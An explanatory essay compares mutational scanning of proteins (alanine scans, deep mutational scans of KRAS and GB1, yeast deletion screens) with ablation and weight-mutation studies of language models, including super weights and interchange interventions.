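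Cunningham and Wells (1989), in *High-resolution epitope mapping of hGH-receptor interactions by alanine-scanning mutagenesis*, used this method to find the parts of human growth hormone that bind its receptor. Earlier evidence suggested that three stretches of the chain were involved, so they made 62 versions of the hormone, each with one amino acid from those stretches changed to alanine. A dozen of the changes weakened binding more than fourfold. One change, at position 174, strengthened it more than fourfold, so the normal side chain there hinders binding.

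Weaker binding could also have meant that the altered hormone had misfolded. To check, Cunningham and Wells tested the mutants with seven antibodies that are sensitive to the hormone's shape. The antibodies still bound strongly, so misfolding probably doesn't explain the dozen large effects.

Biologists often convert a change in affinity into energy, because independent effects multiply in affinity but add in energy:

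energy lost = RT ln(normal affinity / mutant affinity)

At room temperature, RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, so a fourfold loss of affinity corresponds to 0.8 kilocalories per mole. Positions where a mutation causes a large loss are called hot spots, but the cut-off is a convention. *Overcoming phenotypic switching* sets it at 2 kilocalories per mole, about a 29-fold loss, and reports that about 10 per cent of the amino acids in an interface qualify. The other paper sets it at 1 kilocalorie per mole, about a 5-fold loss.

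Clackson and Wells scanned the receptor's side of the interface in *A hot spot of binding energy in a hormone-receptor interface* (1995). A crystal structure had shown that about 30 side chains from each protein touch the other. The researchers replaced the receptor's contact side chains with alanine one at a time and found that a central water-repelling patch, dominated by two tryptophans, accounted for more than three quarters of the binding energy. Most of the other contacts mattered much less, which the crystal structure alone could not have shown.

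A follow-up, *Structural and functional analysis of the 1:1 growth hormone:receptor complex* (1998), found that many of the side chains with large effects contribute to binding indirectly. For example, the arginine at position 43 is positively charged and touches the hormone, but it seems to contribute mainly by packing its carbon chain against one of the two tryptophans, not by attracting the hormone with its charge. A proline probably holds the backbone of the other tryptophan in position. As few as six side chains may contribute binding energy directly. The alanine scan gives the same kind of result for a side chain that binds the hormone and one that positions its neighbour, so the researchers needed a new crystal structure, further mutants and measurements of binding rates to distinguish them.

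They also changed several amino acids outside the hot spot at once. Replacing seven of them with alanine raised the receptor's affinity up to tenfold, which one would not have predicted from the single changes.

Gray, Hause and Fowler (2017), in *Using large-scale mutagenesis to guide single amino acid scanning experiments*, compared alanine with other amino acids as a substitute, using measurements of 34,373 mutations in 14 proteins. Several amino acids, including histidine and asparagine, represented the effects of other substitutions better than alanine did. Alanine was also among the worst at detecting positions where a protein touches its binding partner, although biologists often use it for this purpose.

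Alanine was still a reasonable choice for Clackson and Wells, who wanted to know how much energy each side chain contributes. A larger substitute might get in the binding partner's way even if the original side chain contributed nothing. That would show that the position lies in the interface, but the damage would come from what the experimenter inserted, as with spoofing in neural networks. Histidine or asparagine seems better for finding positions that tolerate few changes, and alanine for estimating what a side chain does.

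Even substituting alanine can remove more than one property of an amino acid. Cells regulate many proteins by attaching a phosphate group to particular amino acids, often serine or threonine. Alanine can't carry a phosphate group, so substituting it prevents attachment at that position. *Methods for studying the effects of phosphorylation patterns in proteins* warns that the substitution also removes a group that can form hydrogen bonds, so it may disturb the structure nearby.

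### Thousands of mutations in one experiment

An alanine scan tries one substitute at each position, although 19 are possible. Deep mutational scanning can measure them all together. Wei and Li (2023), in *Deep mutational scanning*, describe the procedure, which has these steps:

1. **Build a library of variants.** Copying the gene with an error-prone enzyme is cheap, but many amino acid changes require two neighbouring DNA letters to change together, which rarely happens this way. Synthetic DNA with random letters at a chosen position can produce all 19 substitutions.
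2. **Select.** Put the variants into cells and grow the cells under conditions where growth depends on the protein. Cells with working variants multiply faster than the rest.
3. **Sequence.** Read the DNA before and after selection and count how often each variant appears.
4. **Score.** Compare each variant's change in count with that of the normal sequence.

The selection step must make growth depend on the function of interest. To measure binding, *The genetic landscape of a physical interaction* fuses the two proteins to complementary halves of an enzyme that lets yeast grow in the presence of the drug methotrexate. When the proteins bind, the halves form a working enzyme, so stronger binding means faster growth.

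Suppose a variant falls from 1,000 reads to 250, while the normal sequence rises from 10,000 to 20,000. The variant's ratio is 250/1,000 = 0.25 and the normal ratio is 2, so

score = log₂(0.25 / 2) = log₂(0.125) = −3

The variant has become 2³ = 8 times rarer relative to the normal sequence. Biologists compare the two because raw counts also depend on how much DNA the experimenter sequences. Even a variant that stayed at 1,000 reads would score log₂(1/2) = −1.

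A variant that fell from 4 reads to 1 would also score −3, but that score would be much less reliable. If random variation in the counts were the only source of error, the standard error would be about 0.1 for the variant with 1,000 reads and 1.6 for the one with four. The size of a score also depends on the length of the selection. If the cells had grown for twice as long at the same rates, the first variant would have scored −6. Scores for the same protein can therefore differ considerably between two experiments even when the growth rates are the same.

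### Damaged binding site or unfolded protein

A mutation can stop a protein from binding by damaging the binding site, or by making the protein unfold, which destroys the site. A selection for binding produces a low score in both cases. This is the main confound in reading these scans, and it can affect most of the data.

*The energetic and allosteric landscape for KRAS inhibition* (Weng, Faure and colleagues, 2023) reports how single substitutions in KRAS, a signalling protein mutated in about 10 per cent of cancers, affect its binding to another protein, RAF1. Of 3,231 substitutions, 2,019 reduced binding. Many of these were far from the binding site, in the protein's core, where the side chains mostly hold the structure together. Reduced binding therefore doesn't by itself show that the altered position is part of the binding site.

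The obvious remedy is to measure the amount of folded protein as well. Faure and colleagues did this for an SH3 and a PDZ domain, two common types of protein-binding unit, in *Mapping the energetic and allosteric landscapes of protein binding domains* (2022). Weng and colleagues applied the method to KRAS. The method uses two versions of the yeast selection. In the binding version, KRAS and its partner each carry half of the enzyme. In the abundance version, as *Deep mutational scanning* explains, only the protein under study carries a half, and the cell makes plenty of the other half. Growth then depends on how much of the protein is present, whether or not it can bind its partner.

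A small calculation shows why both are necessary. Let F be the ratio of folded to unfolded protein when no partner is present, and let B be the ratio of bound to unbound protein among the folded copies. If only folded protein can bind, then

folded share without a partner = F / (1 + F)

bound share = FB / (1 + F + FB)

| Invented protein | F | B | Folded share | Bound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
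| Normal | 100 | 1 | 99% | 50% |
| Mutation that destabilises the fold | 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| Mutation in the binding site | 100 | 0.5 | 99% | 33% |

The two mutations reduce binding equally, and only the folded share distinguishes them.

A mutation can still weaken the fold while barely changing the folded share. If F falls from 100 to 50, the folded share falls only from 99 to 98 per cent, which is hard to measure. In a protein that another mutation has already weakened to F = 1, halving F lowers the folded share from 50 to 33 per cent. Weng and colleagues therefore measured each mutation in normal KRAS and, typically, in ten versions that already had another mutation. Their library had more than 26,500 variants, of which over 23,300 had two mutations.

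They then estimated the changes in folding and binding energy with MoCHI, software that Faure and Lehner (2024) describe in full. It fits a neural network with a restricted structure. One part adds up the energy changes from a variant's mutations, and the next converts the totals into the shares of folded and bound protein with equations like those above. The fitted numbers therefore have a physical meaning if the equations are right. The model accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in abundance and 91 per cent of the variation in binding among double mutants that were not used to fit it. Its energy estimates also agreed closely with test-tube measurements (a correlation of 0.95).

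After this separation, 2,241 of 3,453 substitutions harmed folding, but only 843 of 3,301 harmed binding itself. The binding energies were also much better than the raw binding scores at locating the binding site. A random position inside the interface had a larger average effect than a random position outside it about 80 per cent of the time with binding energies, and 65 per cent with raw binding scores.

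Even after correcting for folding, not every remaining effect comes from the interface. Weng and colleagues found 361 mutations, at 74 positions outside the interface, that weakened binding more than the average interface mutation did. Biologists call such effects at a distance allostery. Many of these mutations are in the pocket where KRAS holds a small molecule that switches it on or off. Some mutations there weaken binding to most partners but strengthen binding to a synthetic protein that recognises KRAS in its "off" state, so they probably push KRAS towards that state. In a model with only one folded state, this shift appears as a change in binding energy. Weng and colleagues accept that separating the mechanisms behind allosteric effects will take further experiments.

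Testing all 19 substitutions also helps to identify what a side chain contributes. At position 40 of KRAS, only phenylalanine can replace the normal tyrosine without weakening binding to RAF1. Both have an aromatic ring, which suggests that binding depends on the ring, and in the crystal structure the ring contacts an arginine on RAF1. At position 38, every substitution for the normal aspartate weakens binding, even glutamate, which is also negatively charged but has a slightly longer side chain. An alanine scan could show that both positions matter but not that they matter for different reasons.

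### Epistasis in GB1

Biologists also use double mutants to measure epistasis. The best-known data come from GB1, a small bacterial protein domain that binds antibodies. In 2014, Olson and colleagues measured how mutations at 55 of its positions affect binding. These positions allow 1,045 single mutants (55 × 19) and 536,085 double mutants. According to *MAVE-NN*, which reanalyses the data, the experiment covered all of the single mutants and 530,737 of the double mutants.

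If W is a variant's fitness relative to the normal protein, *Allostery and Epistasis* calculates the epistasis between mutations a and b as

ln W_ab − ln W_a − ln W_b

This is the interaction formula for network components on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each of two mutations alone halves fitness. Without epistasis, the double mutant would have a fitness of 0.25. If the measured value is 0.05, the epistasis is ln(0.05/0.25) = −1.6, and if it is 0.5, the epistasis is +0.7.

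Epistasis can be non-zero even when the two positions don't interact. Suppose two mutations, anywhere in the protein, each make F ten times smaller. Their energies add, so F falls from 100 to 10 with either one and to 1 with both. One mutation lowers the folded share by 8 points, from 99 per cent to 91, but both together lower it by 49, to 50 per cent, and the formula gives an epistasis of −0.5. A stable protein can lose some stability and stay mostly folded, but the first mutation uses up that margin.

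Biologists call this global or nonspecific epistasis. *Epistasis: Just say no!* argues that it is only a curved relationship between what mutations do and what the experimenter measures, not an interaction. That seems right as a claim about mechanism, but predicting a double mutant's fitness still requires accounting for the curve. This matters for GB1 because its measured fitness depends on both folding and binding. *MAVE-NN* handles the curve by giving each mutation an additive effect on a hidden quantity and learning how that quantity maps to the measurement. The additive effects alone identified the positions known to be critical for binding, including 27, 31 and 43.

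Specific interactions remain at some positions. Wu and colleagues, in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, chose four positions in GB1 that account for 12 of its 20 strongest positive interactions between pairs, and built a library of all 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations of amino acids at those positions. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* fitted these data with a model that has a term for every amino acid at each position and for every pair of amino acids at different positions, 2,481 terms in total. The model accounted for 82 per cent of the variation. Measurement error could not explain all of the rest. Some of it may come from interactions among three or four positions, and some from global epistasis, because the model had no curve for it.

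### The dispute over higher orders

*A thermodynamic cycle to predict the competitive inhibition outcomes* notes that researchers still disagree about how much interactions among three or more positions matter. If interactions between pairs are enough to predict how mutants with three or more changes behave, nobody has to measure those mutants. The 55 positions of GB1 allow about 180 million triple mutants, more than 300 times the number of double mutants.

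In *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships*, Sethi and Zou looked for higher-order interactions with an "epistatic transformer", a network whose number of attention layers limits how many positions can interact. One layer allows interactions between two positions, two layers up to four, and three layers up to eight. If adding a layer improves the predictions, the data presumably contain interactions of a higher order. Across ten sets of measurements, the contribution of higher-order interactions varied a good deal between proteins and was often modest overall, but it could be important for predicting the function of sequences unlike those in the training data.

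eLife published the study with three reviews. The reviewers found the approach original. One objected that the comparisons were mainly with additive models and sometimes with simple pairwise ones, and that the interactions inside the network remain opaque. Another wanted a comparison with MoCHI and asked which interactions mattered and whether they made structural sense.

The most serious objection is that the results may depend on how Sethi and Zou model global epistasis. They use an S-shaped curve, and a reviewer questioned whether that shape is adequate. If it isn't, the network's extra layers could correct the curve, and the improvement would look like higher-order interaction. In the folding example, a third mutation like the other two would lower the folded share to 9 per cent. Measured by folded share, the three mutations have a three-way interaction, although their energies only add.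 Until someone shows that the results hold with other curves, the higher-order estimates are best read as what one particular model of global epistasis leaves unexplained.

### Other conditions and other functions

Geneticists have scanned whole genomes in a similar way, by deleting one gene at a time. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* describes a collection of yeast strains, released in 2002, that each lack exactly one gene. *Quantitative Genome-Wide Analysis of Yeast Deletion Strain Sensitivities* (Tucker and Fields, 2004) reports that about 4,800 of the strains with a single set of chromosomes can survive. A scan that only recorded survival in ordinary conditions would classify all the genes missing from these strains as unnecessary.

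Tucker and Fields exposed the strains to hydrogen peroxide, menadione, ibuprofen and mefloquine, because a cell can often survive the loss of a gene or a low dose of a chemical, but not both. For example, deleting a gene that helps repair peroxide damage may have no effect until the cell is exposed to peroxide. In terms of epistasis, the deletion and the chemical have a strong negative interaction.

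A drug's chemogenomic profile is the set of strains whose sensitivity to the drug differs from normal. *Utilizing yeast chemogenomic profiles for the prediction of pharmacogenomic associations in humans* cites an experiment by Parsons and colleagues, who compared the profiles of 12 compounds with the results of deleting genes in pairs. A drug that blocks a gene's product should affect the cell much as deleting the gene does, so both should do the most harm to the same strains. Biologists can use this resemblance to look for a drug's target. Hillenmeyer, Ericson and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic analysis of genome-wide fitness data in yeast*, used fitness data to study the functions of genes and the action of drugs.

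Sensitivity to a chemical is only a clue to a gene's function. A strain without the gene may die because it can't repair the damage, or because it can't pump the chemical out. Testing chemicals that cause the same damage but leave the cell by different routes would help to tell these apart. Genes that yeast can't live without need another approach, since deleting them leaves no strain to test. Biologists can instead use yeast that carries two copies of each gene and delete only one, which reduces the gene's activity without removing it.

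A deep mutational scan measures the function that its selection step depends on, so a protein with two unrelated functions needs two selections. In ducks, for example, one of the proteins in the lens of the eye is also an enzyme in sugar metabolism. A scan that selects for enzyme activity would find the positions that the reaction needs, but it could miss positions that matter only for keeping the lens transparent.

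KRAS is a milder case because its functions all involve binding. Weng and colleagues still measured each function separately. Three of its natural partners, RAF1, PIK3CG and RALGDS, bind to much the same surface. The table gives the effects of many substitutions at positions 37 and 38, and of some water-repelling ones at positions 36 and 39.

| Position | Binding to RAF1 | Binding to PIK3CG | Binding to RALGDS |
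|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | weaker | weaker | weaker |
| 37 | weaker | stronger | weaker |
| 36 | kept | weaker | weaker |
| 39 | weaker | weaker | kept |

A biologist who measured only binding to RAF1 would find that positions 37 and 38 are both needed and might describe them the same way. That description would be wrong for PIK3CG, which binds many position 37 mutants more strongly than it binds normal KRAS.

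## Mutating a language model's weights, and how far the comparison with biology holds

When a biologist mutates a gene, every copy of the protein has the altered amino acid. The closest equivalent in a network is to change a weight, which alters the computation at every token of every prompt. *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to apply the biologists' method to two language models.

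### A screen of 224 matrices

The models were Meta's Llama2-7b and Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Each has 32 layers with seven large weight matrices per layer, 224 in all. In the attention block, Q and K determine which positions a head attends to, V determines what it takes from them, and O writes the result to the residual stream. In the MLP block, Gate and Up read from the stream and together set the neurons' activations, and Down writes to the stream.

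Hu and colleagues divided each matrix into squares of 64 by 64 weights and altered one square at a time. They set all 4,096 weights in the square to zero, or to the matrix's highest or lowest value. Llama2-7b has about 6.5 billion weights in these matrices, which makes about 1.6 million squares.

The prompts asked for a sorting program in Python (run with two random seeds) or Java, and for descriptions of the fruit fly's life cycle, Newton's work and the cancer protein p53. They also included 21 multiple-choice questions on international law. Any difference from the intact model's output counted as a phenotype, the biologists' word for an observable trait, and a mutation that produced no difference counted as silent.

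Zeroing a square was mostly silent. Extreme values usually produced phenotypes several orders of magnitude more often, so Hu and colleagues analysed only those. They found that:

- The squares that affected the output, especially the most harmful ones, clustered in rows and columns. In most V matrices, the mutations with the lowest exam scores were in column 39 in Llama2-7b and column 32 in Zephyr, counting in columns of squares.
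- Many matrices had complementary columns. Where the maximum changed the output in one column, the minimum tended to do so in the other.
- The maps of sensitive squares were most alike for the two Python runs, then for Python and Java. Maps for code and for descriptions had less in common, and programs changed less often than descriptions.
- In Zephyr's layer-30 Down matrix, mutations in a few columns badly disrupted all three descriptions, but no mutation anywhere in the matrix changed any of the 21 answers.

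Most phenotypes were mild, such as one different answer out of 21. The severe ones included some from Zephyr's layer-28 Gate matrix, where every mutation that changed the exam answers made the model reply to some or all questions with something other than A, B, C or D. When a mutant did give a letter, the letter matched the intact model's, whether right or wrong. Hu and colleagues infer that some of these mutants kept the model's knowledge but could not deliver it consistently, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown.

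### What an extreme value does

Each square has 4,096 weights, so an effect can't be traced to any one of them. The replacement values are a bigger problem. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) reports that the weights of various models follow a bell curve. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of such weights, the largest would be about 5.3 standard deviations from the mean, and real matrices can have larger outliers.

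By a rough calculation, setting a square to the maximum disturbs the output about five times as much as zeroing it. Suppose the weights have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, and the inputs are independent with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each output of the matrix is a sum of 4,096 products and typically has a size of √4,096 × σ = 64σ. A square supplies 64 of those products, so zeroing it removes about 8σ, an eighth of the output's usual size. Setting the square to the maximum inserts 5.3σ times the sum of 64 inputs, or about 42σ, and inserts the same number into all 64 outputs, which normal weights would almost never do. The extreme mutations therefore measure mainly how a large artificial signal affects the model, and only slightly what the original weights contributed.

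The patterns in the maps may have a similar origin. For one token position, and as long as the effect is small enough to treat as linear, the inserted signal changes the model's preference between two tokens by about

v × X × G

where v is the inserted value, X is the sum of the square's 64 inputs, and G is the sum of the effects that the 64 outputs have on the preference. Squares in the same column share X, and squares in the same row share G. If X is very large for one column, mutations will do harm all the way down it. If X is positive for one column and negative for another, the maximum in the first acts like the minimum in the second, which is the complementary pattern. Both patterns could therefore appear in a matrix whose weights have no interesting organisation.

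This explanation is an inference from the design, not a finding of Hu and colleagues. One could test it by computing X and G from the intact model and checking how well their product predicts the maps. The explanation fits their observation that the complementary pattern was stronger with one random seed than with the other, since G depends on which tokens are competing. The Gate matrices had a more lopsided pattern, which Hu and colleagues link to the nonlinear function that follows Gate.

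### Long texts and short answers

A long text also offers more chances for a difference than a short answer. Suppose a mutation has a 1 per cent chance of changing each token, independently of the others. The probability of at least one change would be 78 per cent (1 − 0.99^150) in a text of 150 tokens, 95 per cent in a text of 300 tokens, and only 19 per cent in 21 one-letter answers. Hu and colleagues, who don't make this calculation, limited the programs and the fruit fly text to 150 tokens and the other two descriptions to 300. A mutation could therefore seem to matter for descriptions and not for exam questions even if it affected every token equally.

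The model also sampled its longer texts, choosing each token at random according to its probability. With a fixed seed, the intact model produces the same text each time, but a slight shift in probabilities can change one token, and the model then continues from a different text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which studies tiny numerical differences between runs of the same model, finds that they matter for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for probabilities near 0 or 1. Using the same 1 per cent for every token is therefore too simple. Much of a sorting program is predictable, which may be why programs changed less often than descriptions of the same maximum length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites a clear link between longer outputs and lower consistency, even without any mutation.

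Length can't fully explain how often mutations changed the output, because Llama2-7b's 21 answers changed about as often as its long texts. Zephyr's answers changed less often than its long texts, and in more than a third of its matrices no mutation changed an answer. Perhaps Llama2-7b's chosen letter was only slightly more probable than another on several questions. Recording the probability of each letter would have shown whether this was so, and whether mutations in Zephyr's layer-30 Down matrix made it less confident in its answers.

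Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, avoided the problem of sampling by always taking the most probable token. They flipped one random bit in one weight or activation and measured accuracy, averaged over three models. When a weight was faulty from the start of the run, accuracy fell from 76.3 to 74.9 per cent on multiple-choice science questions and from 42.4 to 38.2 per cent on programming problems. On school mathematics, which requires long answers as programming does, it fell only from 61.2 to 59.3 per cent. Faults introduced after the first token hardly affected the multiple-choice results, since the first token usually determines the answer.

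### Mutations that produce verse

A set of "writer" mutations in Zephyr turned the model's description of the fruit fly's life cycle into a poem or a dialogue. Hu and colleagues gave such mutants 151 prompts. One mutant began 101 of its responses with "staring", while the intact model's most common first word was "The", in 76 responses. The best writer mutants gave the same exam answers as the intact model and generally did well on 101 literary prompts, but they did noticeably worse on 50 factual statements. Mutations that favoured the same first word were mostly in the same row or in a few rows of squares, even when they were in different matrices and layers.

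The shared rows suggest that the mutation may simply make "staring" a likely first word, and the model then continues from that opening. A row of squares in a Down matrix writes to 64 channels of the residual stream, and an extreme value shifts all 64 by the same amount. At the end of the network, this shift raises the scores of some tokens more than others. The stream has the same channels in every layer, so shifts from different layers could favour the same word. This explanation is more plausible for layer 30 than for layer 1, whose output passes through many more layers.

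A researcher could check this by giving the intact Zephyr the same prompts and forcing its first word to be "staring". If it also wrote verse, we wouldn't need to assume that the altered weights have a special connection with poetry. Hu and colleagues don't report this control.

### Single weights that ruin a model

Zeroing thousands of weights usually does nothing, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that zeroing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to produce text. They call such a weight a super weight. Their main example is in the Down matrix of layer 2 of Llama-7B. The table below includes perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 6 equally likely tokens.

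| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1 | 5.7 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2 | 6.1 |
| Without the super weight, but with the activation it creates restored | 50.1 | 721 |

The 7,000 other weights are a strong control because some of them are larger than the super weight. The super weight matters because it multiplies an already large activation, producing an enormous value in one channel of the residual stream that persists through the later layers. Restoring this value recovers about 43 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in another way. Removing the weight makes very common words more probable. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent, but the altered model's most probable next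 word is "the", at 9.0 per cent.

This weight can be vital without storing much of what the model knows. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced such enormous activations in several Llama and Qwen models. They appear mainly at the first token of a text, almost regardless of what that token is. The model rescales the stream before each block reads it, and the enormous values then dominate so completely that the blocks receive nearly the same vector every time. Later layers rely on this vector as a constant, so a weight that helps create it can be vital while carrying almost no information about the text.

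Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different ways of rescaling. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to between 92 and 520, and perplexity was about the same or slightly better, at 9.8 to 10.0 compared with 10.1 for the ordinary model. A language model doesn't need extreme activations to do well, though an ordinary one may fail if they are removed. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the new models still had super weights.

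Super weights may also account for the sensitive columns in V matrices. Yu and colleagues list a super weight that writes to channel 2,533 of the stream in Llama2-7b and one that writes to channel 2,070 in Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr derives. Column 39 of a V matrix reads channels 2,496 to 2,559, and column 32 reads channels 2,048 to 2,111. If the columns had nothing to do with super weights, two such matches would be unlikely (about 1 in 2,000, allowing for a second sensitive column in Llama2-7b). An enormous input would make X very large, and the whole column would then be sensitive. Neither paper draws this connection. Super weights can't fully explain the sensitivity, because column 39 in Llama2-7b is already sensitive in layer 0, before the super weight in layer 1 has had any effect.

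### Later searches

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the listed super weights in five models and confirmed the collapse in all of them. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. They also ran 1,000 texts through that model, and the same nine weights produced the largest activations every time, so the effect doesn't depend on the prompt.

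They conclude that super weights aren't universal, because zeroing two weights in each of five other models had no measurable effect. But they chose those weights by size, and Yu and colleagues had already shown that very large weights can be dispensable. Testing whether the other models have super weights would require searching the same way, for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the Down matrices.

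Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, gave each weight θ the score

−θ × (slope of the loss with respect to θ)

This is the same estimate as attribution patching with zero as the replacement, applied to weights. Zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, or one in two million, brought Llama 3.2 3B's performance close to zero on most of their tests. Zeroing weights chosen by size or slope alone did less damage. Zeroing the weights with the most negative scores also ruined the model, although the estimate predicts that removing them would *lower* the loss. The score seems useful for finding important weights but unreliable for predicting the effect of zeroing many of them.

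Other searches remove larger units. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, zeroed neurons in order of their sensitivity to noise until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In 21 models, this took only a few neurons, three in some models and 28 in one. The number may depend on the model even when the architectures are similar. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that five neurons were enough in one model that processes images and text, while another needed at least 1,200. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small number of pivotal experts. Experts are alternative MLP blocks that the model selects between for each token.

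### Comparing the two kinds of scan

| | Protein | Network weights |
|---|---|---|
| Site | An amino acid with a known place in the chain and often in the fold | One number, or a group of numbers that may have nothing in common |
| Substitutes | 19 other amino acids | Any number |
| Phenotype | Usually growth that depends on one chosen function | Any measure of any output |
| Noise | Chance variation in cells and DNA counts | Little if the model always picks the top token, but sampling magnifies small changes |
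| Independent evidence | Crystal structures and related proteins in other species | Separately trained models and earlier stages of training |
| Internal states | Usually a new laboratory test for each one | Every activation on every input |

The order of the neurons in an MLP block is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons' rows in Gate and Up and their columns in Down doesn't change what the model computes. So the 64 neurons that share a square are an arbitrary group, whereas neighbours in a protein are physically joined. The scale of the weights is also partly arbitrary. Doubling a neuron's weights in Up and halving its weights in Down leaves the output unchanged, but it can change the largest value in either matrix. Two models that respond identically to every prompt could therefore have different maps of maximum mutations, although zeroing the same single weight would have the same effect in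 both.

Amino acids differ in ways that chemists understand, so the substitutes that a position tolerates are evidence of what it does. At one position in KRAS, binding was preserved only when the substitute also had a ring. A weight has no such set of alternatives, but an experimenter can vary it gradually. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that some increases improved accuracy slightly. Flipping single bits does give a fixed set of substitutes, 16 for a 16-bit number, but the sizes of the changes differ greatly. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit turns 0.5 into about 0.5005, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into 32,768.

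A deep mutational scan measures phenotype by giving each variant a graded score relative to the normal protein. A similar score for a network would be the log probability that the mutated model assigns to a fixed text, such as the intact model's own response. Using a fixed text avoids the noise of free generation, where one changed token can alter everything that follows. The choice of measure also affects how severe a mutation appears. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, perplexity rose 4,400-fold, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent.

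A position that stays the same in related proteins across many species probably matters, because natural selection has removed most changes there. Fine-tuned models are a poor substitute for related species. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates in Llama-2-7B and its chat version, but the chat version began as a copy, and brief further training is a weak test of whether a weight could have moved. Separately trained models are better evidence. Their weights don't correspond one to one, but the same mechanism can recur, such as the enormous activation at the first token.

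Network researchers have a clear advantage over biologists in studying internal states. They can restore one activation after removing a weight, as Yu and colleagues did, and measure how much of the damage that activation accounts for. Hu and colleagues recorded only outputs, so their screen did not use this advantage.

### Practices worth borrowing

Biologists who measure binding also measure how much of the protein is present, since a mutation can reduce binding by unfolding the protein. A screen of weights needs a second measure, of general damage, for a similar reason. This could be the change in log probability on ordinary text. Researchers could then compare squares where mutations do equal general damage and check whether mutating them harms different tasks. Completely separating the two kinds of harm would be harder than in proteins, because the KRAS researchers had equations that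 relate folding to binding and nobody has an equivalent for networks.

Controls matter as much as the second measure. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), which investigates why heads attend so much to the first token, provides a good small-scale example. It reports that zeroing three columns of the K matrices at channels with enormous activations reduced this attention, while zeroing three random columns had almost no effect. It also reports transplanting components to test whether they were sufficient to produce the effect. A suitable control for a screen that inserts extreme values would be to shuffle the weights within each square, which destroys their arrangement without changing their sizes.

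Combining two mutations can reveal effects that neither produces alone. Geneticists call it synthetic lethality when two mutations together kill an organism that could survive either one. Meyes and colleagues found something similar in their small digit-reading network. Removing units 12 and 19 together made it misread more than half of the sixes it still read correctly when either unit was removed alone.

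Removing neurons one after another isn't enough to establish such an interaction. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model with one neuron removed gives "Paris" as the capital of France with a probability of 0.74. Removing a second neuron lowers the probability to 0.46, and removing a third lowers it to 0.000005. They describe the collapse as a collective effect, but removing the third neuron alone might do the same damage. Removing it alone, and with each of the others, would show whether the effect is collective.

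Llama2-7b has 1.6 million squares, which form more than a trillion pairs, too many to test. Biology is not a guide to how many would interact, because the estimates differ so widely. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019) cites genetic studies in which 2.3 per cent of double knockouts interacted negatively, but the paper's own model of the worm's nervous system predicts 0.0003 per cent for pairs of neurons. It would make more sense to test pairs for which there is a specific hypothesis, such as a super weight and the weights that produce its large input.

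Yeast geneticists expose the same mutants to many chemicals. The equivalent for a network is to test the same mutants on many prompts of each kind. Hu and colleagues used only three descriptions and one set of exam questions, so they can't separate the effect of the task from the effects of subject, length and format. Asking for one-letter answers about fruit flies and long essays on international law would have helped. The intact model also has to do each task well for damage to be measurable. Huang and colleagues found that faults had little measurable effect on tests in less common languages where the models were already close to guessing.

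## Replacing a component with the function it is said to perform

Ablation tests whether a network needs a component, but even with good controls and many kinds of prompt, the damage from removing it is only indirect evidence of what it does. A more direct test is to state what the component does, replace it with something that does only that, and see whether the network behaves as before. On Cummins's assembly line, this would mean replacing a worker with a machine that can only tighten bolts. If the line still makes the same product, it needed the worker only to tighten bolts.

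The substitution test means little unless ablating the component harms the network's performance. If the network performs just as well without the component, a replacement that does nothing would also pass.

### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher claims that one component holds the sum of the first two. On 1 + 2 + 3, the component should hold 3, and later layers should add the third number to get 6. The easiest substitute to find is the component's own output on another input, as in the test with Anna and Maria. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. It is activation patching in which the researcher must use the component's description to predict the new answer.

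If the researcher inserts the component's output from 4 + 5 + 6 into the run on 1 + 2 + 3, the answer should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. This isn't the right answer to either sum, so the network is unlikely to give it by accident. Other descriptions predict other answers:

| What the component supplies | Answer with its output from 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer with its output from 0 + 3 + 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 6 |
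| The first number only | 9 | 5 |
| The total of all three | 15 | 11 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |
| The first two numbers, stored separately | 12 | 6 |

The second swap leaves the sum of the first two numbers at 3, so it should change nothing. This test is weak on its own because an unused component would also pass it. Together, the two swaps rule out every alternative in the table except the last, in which the component stores both numbers and a later layer adds them.

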